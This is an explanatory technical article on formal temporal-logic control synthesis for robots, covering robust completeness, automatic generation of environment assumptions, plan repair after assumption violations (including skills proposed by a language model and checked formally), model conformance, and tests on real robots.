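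So when the program ends in failure, the user doesn't know whether the robot can't do the task or the certificates were too conservative. DeCastro and colleagues planned to give users more feedback in such cases and to study how much the outcome depends on the initial abstraction.

Full completeness is probably unattainable for nonlinear dynamics, because some tasks are only just possible, and no finite-precision computation can decide all of those cases. In *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Li, Sun and Liu (2021) prove a slightly weaker property, robust completeness. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find a controller if the task would still be possible with small disturbances added to the dynamics.

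The algorithm works backwards from the goal, using boxes of states. For each box, it computes an outer bound on where the robot could be one time step later under a given command. If some command takes the whole box into the target set, the box is good. If no command takes any part of it there, the algorithm discards the box, and otherwise it cuts the box in half and tries again, down to a minimum width $\varepsilon$. It tries only commands on a grid with spacing $\mu$. Let $\rho$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how much a small change in the state or the command can change the next state. If $\rho(\varepsilon + \mu) \le \delta$, then

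$$\mathrm{Win}^{\delta} \subseteq W \subseteq \mathrm{Win}$$

Here $W$ is the set of starting states that the algorithm returns, $\mathrm{Win}$ is the set from which the task is possible, and $\mathrm{Win}^{\delta}$ is the set from which it is possible despite disturbances of size up to $\delta$ at every step. The right-hand inclusion is soundness, and the left-hand one is robust completeness. If $W$ is empty, no controller can guarantee the task under disturbances of size up to $\delta$.

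Li and colleagues illustrate this with a point on the interval from 0 to 2. At each step it jumps from $x$ to $1 + u(x-1)$, where the controller picks $u$ between $-0.9$ and $-0.8$, so the point lands on the other side of 1, somewhat closer to it. The task is to visit the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 and then the one from 0.5 to 0.6. With $\varepsilon = \mu = 0.005$ and $\rho = 1$, the theorem holds for $\delta = 0.01$.

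A point that starts at 0.01 can do the task. With $u = -0.9$ it jumps to 1.891 and then to 0.198, just inside the first interval. But if a disturbance of 0.01 shifts the first landing to 1.881, the closest it can get on the next jump is 0.207, which is outside the interval. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find this starting state. Near zero, the algorithm returns only the states up to 0.003, although the task is possible from all states up to 0.012.

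The theorem covers tasks that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize, a class that includes patrolling several areas forever. For other LTL tasks, the algorithm is sound but may miss solutions. The tasks in the 2021 paper also depend only on the robot's own state, not on outside events such as a defect appearing. *Robustly Complete Temporal Logic Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis on the same approach, does apply it to reactive locomotion planning, as well as to parallel parking.

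### The cost of covering every state

Robust completeness requires the algorithm to examine the whole state space, and the number of boxes grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ for $n$ state variables. Li and colleagues compared their method, which cuts boxes only where necessary, with the usual uniform grid, which requires storing every transition between cells:

| System | State variables | Adaptive boxes | Uniform grid |
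|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine compressor | 2 | 6.1 hours, 0.36 GB | 1.4 hours, 118 GB |
| Car-like robot, patrolling three areas | 3 | 9.3 minutes, 0.33 GB | 12 seconds, 3.0 GB |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 11.5 hours, 5.5 GB | needed over 750 GB |

The engine has the fewest state variables, but it used a lot of memory because its cells had to be about a thousand times narrower than the car's. Adaptive boxes save much memory but usually take longer to compute. For the arm, the uniform grid needed more memory than a node on a computing cluster had. Even the adaptive method could handle the arm in a tolerable time only after Li and colleagues replaced the arm's equations of motion with simpler ones. They used the original equations to convert the resulting commands into torques.

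The car is the closest match to the inspection robot, but comparing its 12 seconds with 57 minutes isn't fair. The car can stop and reverse, its task involves no outside events, and the computation ran on different hardware.

Funnels gain the advantage over grids as the number of state variables grows, because they cover only the regions around selected trajectories. For Jaffar's 12-variable quadrotor, one round of the funnel computation took minutes. A grid with only ten cells per variable would have a trillion cells, and halving the cell width would multiply that number by 4,096.

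## Missions that need assumptions about people, doors and the robot itself

Sometimes the robot's dynamics rule out every plan for a task, however well the abstraction describes them. The user then has to change the specification, usually by assuming more about the robot's surroundings. For example, a robot may be too close to a closing door to stop in time. In their 2014 paper, DeCastro and colleagues make the mission achievable by assuming that the door never closes while the robot is within one meter of it. Their algorithm finds such assumptions automatically, and the user accepts or rejects them.

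### Finding the missing assumption

The algorithm uses a fine grid instead of funnels. For each cell and each command, it lists the cells where the robot could be one time step later. Two robots that start a distance $r$ apart and receive the same command are at most $re^{L\tau}$ apart after a time $\tau$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. With cells of width $\eta$, the list contains every cell whose center lies within

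$$\frac{\eta}{2}e^{L\tau} + \frac{\eta}{2}$$

of the point that the robot would reach from the center of its current cell. The list usually has several entries, and the synthesis game leaves the choice between them to the environment. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values, the robot picks a command, and the environment picks the cell where the robot ends up.

If the robot can't win this game, the algorithm computes a counterstrategy, a strategy for the environment that defeats the robot. The counterstrategy can cause either a deadlock, in which the robot reaches a state where it has no legal move, or a livelock, in which the robot always has a legal move but a repeating pattern of sensor readings keeps it from one of its goals forever.

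DeCastro and colleagues illustrate this on a four-by-four grid, with cells numbered row by row from $x_1$ in the top left corner. The robot must visit a region r2 in the lower left when a sensor is off and stay out of it when the sensor is on. The robot's moves are limited, and from any of the four cells in the upper left corner, every sequence of commands eventually takes it into r2. The environment can therefore make the mission fail by turning the sensor on when the robot is in $x_5$, right above r2.

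The algorithm searches backwards from this deadlock and collects every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it. It finds all four corner cells in one search, which saves computing a new counterstrategy for each. For each cell it adds an assumption such as

$$\square\big((x_5 \wedge S) \Rightarrow \bigcirc \neg sen\big)$$

where $S$ is the command to go south. In words, if the robot is in $x_5$ and heading south, the sensor is off at the next step.

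On its own, this assumption has a perverse effect. When DeCastro and colleagues started the robot outside the corner with the sensor on, it drove towards r2 anyway, because the assumption obliged the environment to turn the sensor off in time. A robot with the same kind of assumption about a door would drive at a closed door and count on it to open. They therefore pair each assumption with a restriction on the robot:

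$$\square\big(\bigcirc sen \Rightarrow \bigcirc \neg(x_5 \wedge S)\big)$$

This keeps the robot out of the state whenever the sensor is on. The robot may commit to entering the state only while the sensor is off, and the environment must then keep the sensor off until the robot is through.

Even after the deadlocks are removed, the environment can still win by livelock. The robot circles through six cells, and each time it reaches $x_7$, where it could go west towards r2, the sensor turns on and forces it south. The sensor then turns off again, which satisfies the original assumption that it will be off infinitely often. The vacuum cleaner in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* can get stuck in the same way if each door opens while the cleaner is far away and closes as soon as it tries to pass. The remedy is to assume that, infinitely often, the robot is in a cell from which it can approach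 its goal and the sensor is off at the next step.

This assumption depends on the robot's own position, so the robot might avoid having to meet its goals by staying away from those cells and making the assumption false. The algorithm checks for this and discards any candidate assumption that the robot can falsify. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar check for specifications in general, which tests whether the robot has a strategy that forces the environment to violate the assumptions made about it.

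A user would struggle to judge a long list of such formulas, so the algorithm condenses them into a distance. In the example, if each cell is one meter wide, the farthest of the four cells is 2.2 meters from the deadlock. The user therefore reads that the sensor must never turn on while the robot is within 2.2 meters of r2. This condition is stricter than necessary because it also covers the cell $x_7$, where none of the formulas against deadlock restricts the sensor.

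### The factory robot

DeCastro and colleagues tested the algorithm on the factory robot that has to keep out of occupied workstations. The robot must keep visiting the two stations and a stockroom. The user's specification assumes that each station is free infinitely often, and that nobody occupies a station while the robot is in it. The robot is a simulated unicycle that can only drive forwards and cannot stop, and its workspace is five meters square.

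The specification is realizable on the plain map but not on the abstraction of the unicycle, which has 2.2 million states. The algorithm took 17 minutes on a laptop to find revisions for 2,040 states of the counterstrategy. It then prompted the user to accept or reject the assumptions that station 1 never becomes occupied while the robot is within 1.32 meters of it, and that station 2 never becomes occupied while the robot is within 1.44 meters of it. After the user accepted both, the new counterstrategy had no deadlocks, and the algorithm prompted the user to accept or reject revisions against livelock. With these added, the specification was realizable. In simulation, the robot kept visiting all three places, and it turned away from station 1 when the station became occupied while the robot was still more than 1.32 meters away.

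Condensing 2,040 states into two sentences makes the decision manageable. The sentences also resemble the user's earlier assumption that nobody enters a station while the robot is inside. The dynamics only enlarge the protected zone, although 1.32 meters is more than a quarter of the workspace's width. Whether people will respect this zone depends on the factory. A gate that locks when the robot approaches would keep them out, but without one, a worker who has never heard of the rule could easily break it.

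DeCastro and colleagues leave the decision to the user because automatic revisions may not match what the user wanted from the mission. But the third question didn't describe the livelock revisions, so the user had to accept or reject them without knowing what they were. The researchers planned to offer several revisions, so that users could trade restrictions on the robot against restrictions on its surroundings.

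### What is lost when an assumption fails

The journal version of this work, *Automated generation of dynamics-based runtime certificates for high-level control* (DeCastro, Ehlers, Rungger and colleagues, 2017), turns each statement that the user accepts into a runtime certificate. A runtime certificate is a condition on the surroundings, whereas a funnel's certificate is a proof computed in advance. The mission's guarantees hold for the robot's actual dynamics as long as these conditions hold while it is working. The authors also added a graphical tool that shows the user the revisions, and they demonstrated the method on two missions with different kinds of abstraction. They had in mind industrial sites with a known layout, where robots work alongside people.

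The effect of violating an assumption depends on its type. DeCastro and colleagues computed the factory controller with a program called Slugs. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough*, a controller from Slugs must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, even if the environment later fails to do something it should do infinitely often. So if the stations keep becoming occupied at the wrong moments forever, the robot may never reach them, but it still won't enter an occupied one. If somebody steps into station 1 when the robot is a meter away, however, the safety rule is no longer guaranteed, because synthesis didn't cover that case.

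Violations of the second type are also easier to detect. A distance and a sensor reading are enough to show that somebody has entered the protected zone, but no finite observation can prove that a station will never be free again.

### Repairing the plan while the robot works

The 2014 method makes a mission possible by adding assumptions about the environment. When an assumption fails, the method in Meng and Kress-Gazit's *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) gives the robot new skills instead. In the paper's opening example, a robot is about to drive through an aisle from an assembly area to a loading area, assuming that an obstacle in the nearby walkway will stay there. The obstacle moves into the aisle. An earlier method would have the user promise that the aisle will repeatedly become clear, and the robot would wait. Meng and Kress-Gazit's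 program instead gives the robot the skill of driving through the walkway.

A monitor checks every observed step against the safety assumptions. If a step violates an assumption $\square\psi$, the program weakens that assumption to $\square(\psi \vee \psi_r)$, where $\psi_r$ describes exactly the step that occurred, so the assumption now permits it. The program then synthesizes a new plan from the current situation. If the weaker assumption makes the specification unrealizable, the program searches for new skills by randomly changing where existing ones start or end. A motion planner then has to find a movement for each new skill. If it can't, the program rules that skill out and continues searching.

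Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated this on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which carried a cup between two tables. In one test, someone put a stone where the robot was going to put a block. The program took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption, 16 seconds to find another place for the block and 1.1 seconds to compute a new plan. In another, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to an area where empty cups are not allowed, and the program took 10.7 seconds to find a way back.

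The Stretch can stand still for 16 seconds while the program searches, but the factory unicycle can't, so it could drive into the occupied station before a repair was ready. The new skills also come from a motion planner, which provides a path but no funnel around it. The test simplified perception by using a motion-capture system to locate the objects and having a person enter the state of the cup on a keyboard.

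Random search becomes too slow as the number of variables grows, so *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a project that also includes Kress-Gazit, uses a language model to propose the new skills. The model first translates the abstraction and the robot's current plan into ordinary language. It then uses these descriptions, the task and the violation to propose skills in a fixed format. Formal methods check the format and then whether the specification is realizable with the new skills. If it isn't, the program analyzes the counterstrategy and gives the model the safety rule the skills break or the goal they fail to reach. The process runs for up to five rounds.

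Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four settings: a small factory, a larger one, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. They used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, and ran each case three times:

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full INPROVF | 35 of 36 |
| Without feedback from the formal analysis | 26 of 36 |
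| Without translation into ordinary language | 20 of 36 |

In the three larger settings, the older random search never finished within the limit of 3,000 seconds. Without a limit, it ran for more than five hours on one case and then ran out of memory. In the small factory, it finished in 144 seconds on average, while INPROVF took 92. INPROVF's time excludes the translation, which took another 82 seconds but is needed only once per setting, before anything goes wrong. Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair because the language model ran on much faster hardware. They also had few test cases, since no standard benchmark exists.

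A bad proposal wastes time but can't corrupt the plan, because the realizability check rejects it. This is a sensible way to use a language model in a system that has to give guarantees. But the check only shows that the new skills would be sufficient if the robot could carry them out. On a robot with difficult dynamics, each new skill would still need a verified controller, which is the problem DeCastro and Kress-Gazit set out to solve.

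### How closely the model must match the robot

Every proof so far also assumes that the robot's equations of motion are right. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write in their 2018 review that a controller is correct for the model, in any environment that the model includes, but "this does not mean that a robot will never fail". Whether the real robot succeeds depends on how accurately the model represents it.

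No model is exact, but a model with a large enough disturbance in it can still cover what the robot does. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, find the size of this disturbance from measurements. For each test $m$, they record the commands and the measured output $y_m(t)$. They then compute the set $\mathcal R^{(m)}(t)$ of all outputs that the model could produce under the same commands. The model is reachset conformant if

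$$y_m(t) \in \mathcal R^{(m)}(t)$$

for every test and at every time. A huge disturbance would achieve this trivially, so they look for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the data.

In a made-up example, a cart obeys $\dot x = u + w$, where $w$ is an unknown disturbance of at most $W$ in either direction. After two seconds at a command of 1 meter per second, the cart should have traveled between $2 - 2W$ and $2 + 2W$ meters. If it stops at 1.90 meters in one test and 2.06 in another, the model conforms to both tests only if $W$ is at least 0.05. If a later test ends at 1.86 meters, the model with $W = 0.05$ no longer conforms, and $W$ must rise to 0.07. Conformance to past tests therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will conform to the next one.

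Liu and colleagues applied the method to a real six-joint Schunk arm. They recorded 33 minutes of motion and treated each sampling instant as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. They compared six models. The simplest contained only the motion of the joint, and the most detailed also included the communication delay and the observer, the program that estimates the joint's speed from its position. For the first joint, the added detail made the reachable sets about 15 times smaller by their measure.

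Liu and colleagues then used each model to design a feedback controller. All the models covered the recorded data, but those without the delay led to gains so high that the real arm became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model gave a position gain about 27 times as high as the most detailed one. They explain that reachset conformance does not guarantee that a controller that is stable on the model will be stable on the robot, and that the original tests had not shown the behavior that the new gains caused. They therefore run the robot with each new controller, check whether the new data still conform, and repeat the design if they don't. The most detailed model passed this check at the first attempt on every joint.

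This approach could strengthen the funnel method by using measurements to determine how large a disturbance each funnel has to tolerate. But Liu and colleagues' efficient method needs linear dynamics, and they describe extending it to nonlinear systems as challenging. Their arm has nearly linear dynamics because its controller cancels most of the nonlinear terms. Composing funnels also depends on the robot's full state, so the measurements would have to cover a vehicle's heading as well as its position.

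### Tests on real robots

DeCastro and colleagues ran the inspection and factory missions only in simulation. The closest hardware test of funnels is in Majumdar and Tedrake's *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2017). They flew a small fixed-wing airplane past obstacles at about 12 miles per hour, in an indoor space with motion capture. Like DeCastro and Kress-Gazit, they computed a library of funnels in advance with sum-of-squares programming. Their funnels allow for bounded disturbances and model errors, and the airplane chains them together during flight, once the obstacles' positions are known.

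DeCastro and Kress-Gazit want the funnels in their library to be large, so that the robot can switch between actions from as many states as possible, whereas Majumdar and Tedrake want the airplane's funnels to be small enough to fit between obstacles. Majumdar and Tedrake give the example of a drone that can either roll sharply and miss some trees by a wide margin or fly straight past them with less room. Comparing the funnels can show that flying straight is the better choice despite the smaller margin, because a gust of wind disturbs the roll much more.

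The flights support the idea that funnels computed from a model can guide a real, fast-moving machine with nonlinear dynamics. They did not test DeCastro and Kress-Gazit's method, because the airplane had no temporal-logic mission and its funnels did not have to meet the requirements of reactive composition.

DeCastro and Kress-Gazit took part in experiments with real robots, together with Javier Alonso-Mora, Vasumathi Raman and Daniela Rus. Their 2015 paper *Collision-Free Reactive Mission and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* deals with teams of robots that share a space with moving obstacles. The computation needed for synthesis grows exponentially with the number of robots and obstacles, so it quickly becomes intractable. In DeCastro's summary, the high-level plan coordinates the robots, and a local planner that is itself guaranteed to avoid collisions steers each one around whatever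 is nearby. The team is guaranteed to complete its task even though the plan doesn't require the locations of all the obstacles.

The researchers used this system to run reactive temporal-logic plans on a team of different kinds of physical robots. The local planner did the work that funnels do in DeCastro and Kress-Gazit's method, so the experiments don't show how well funnels would perform on hardware.
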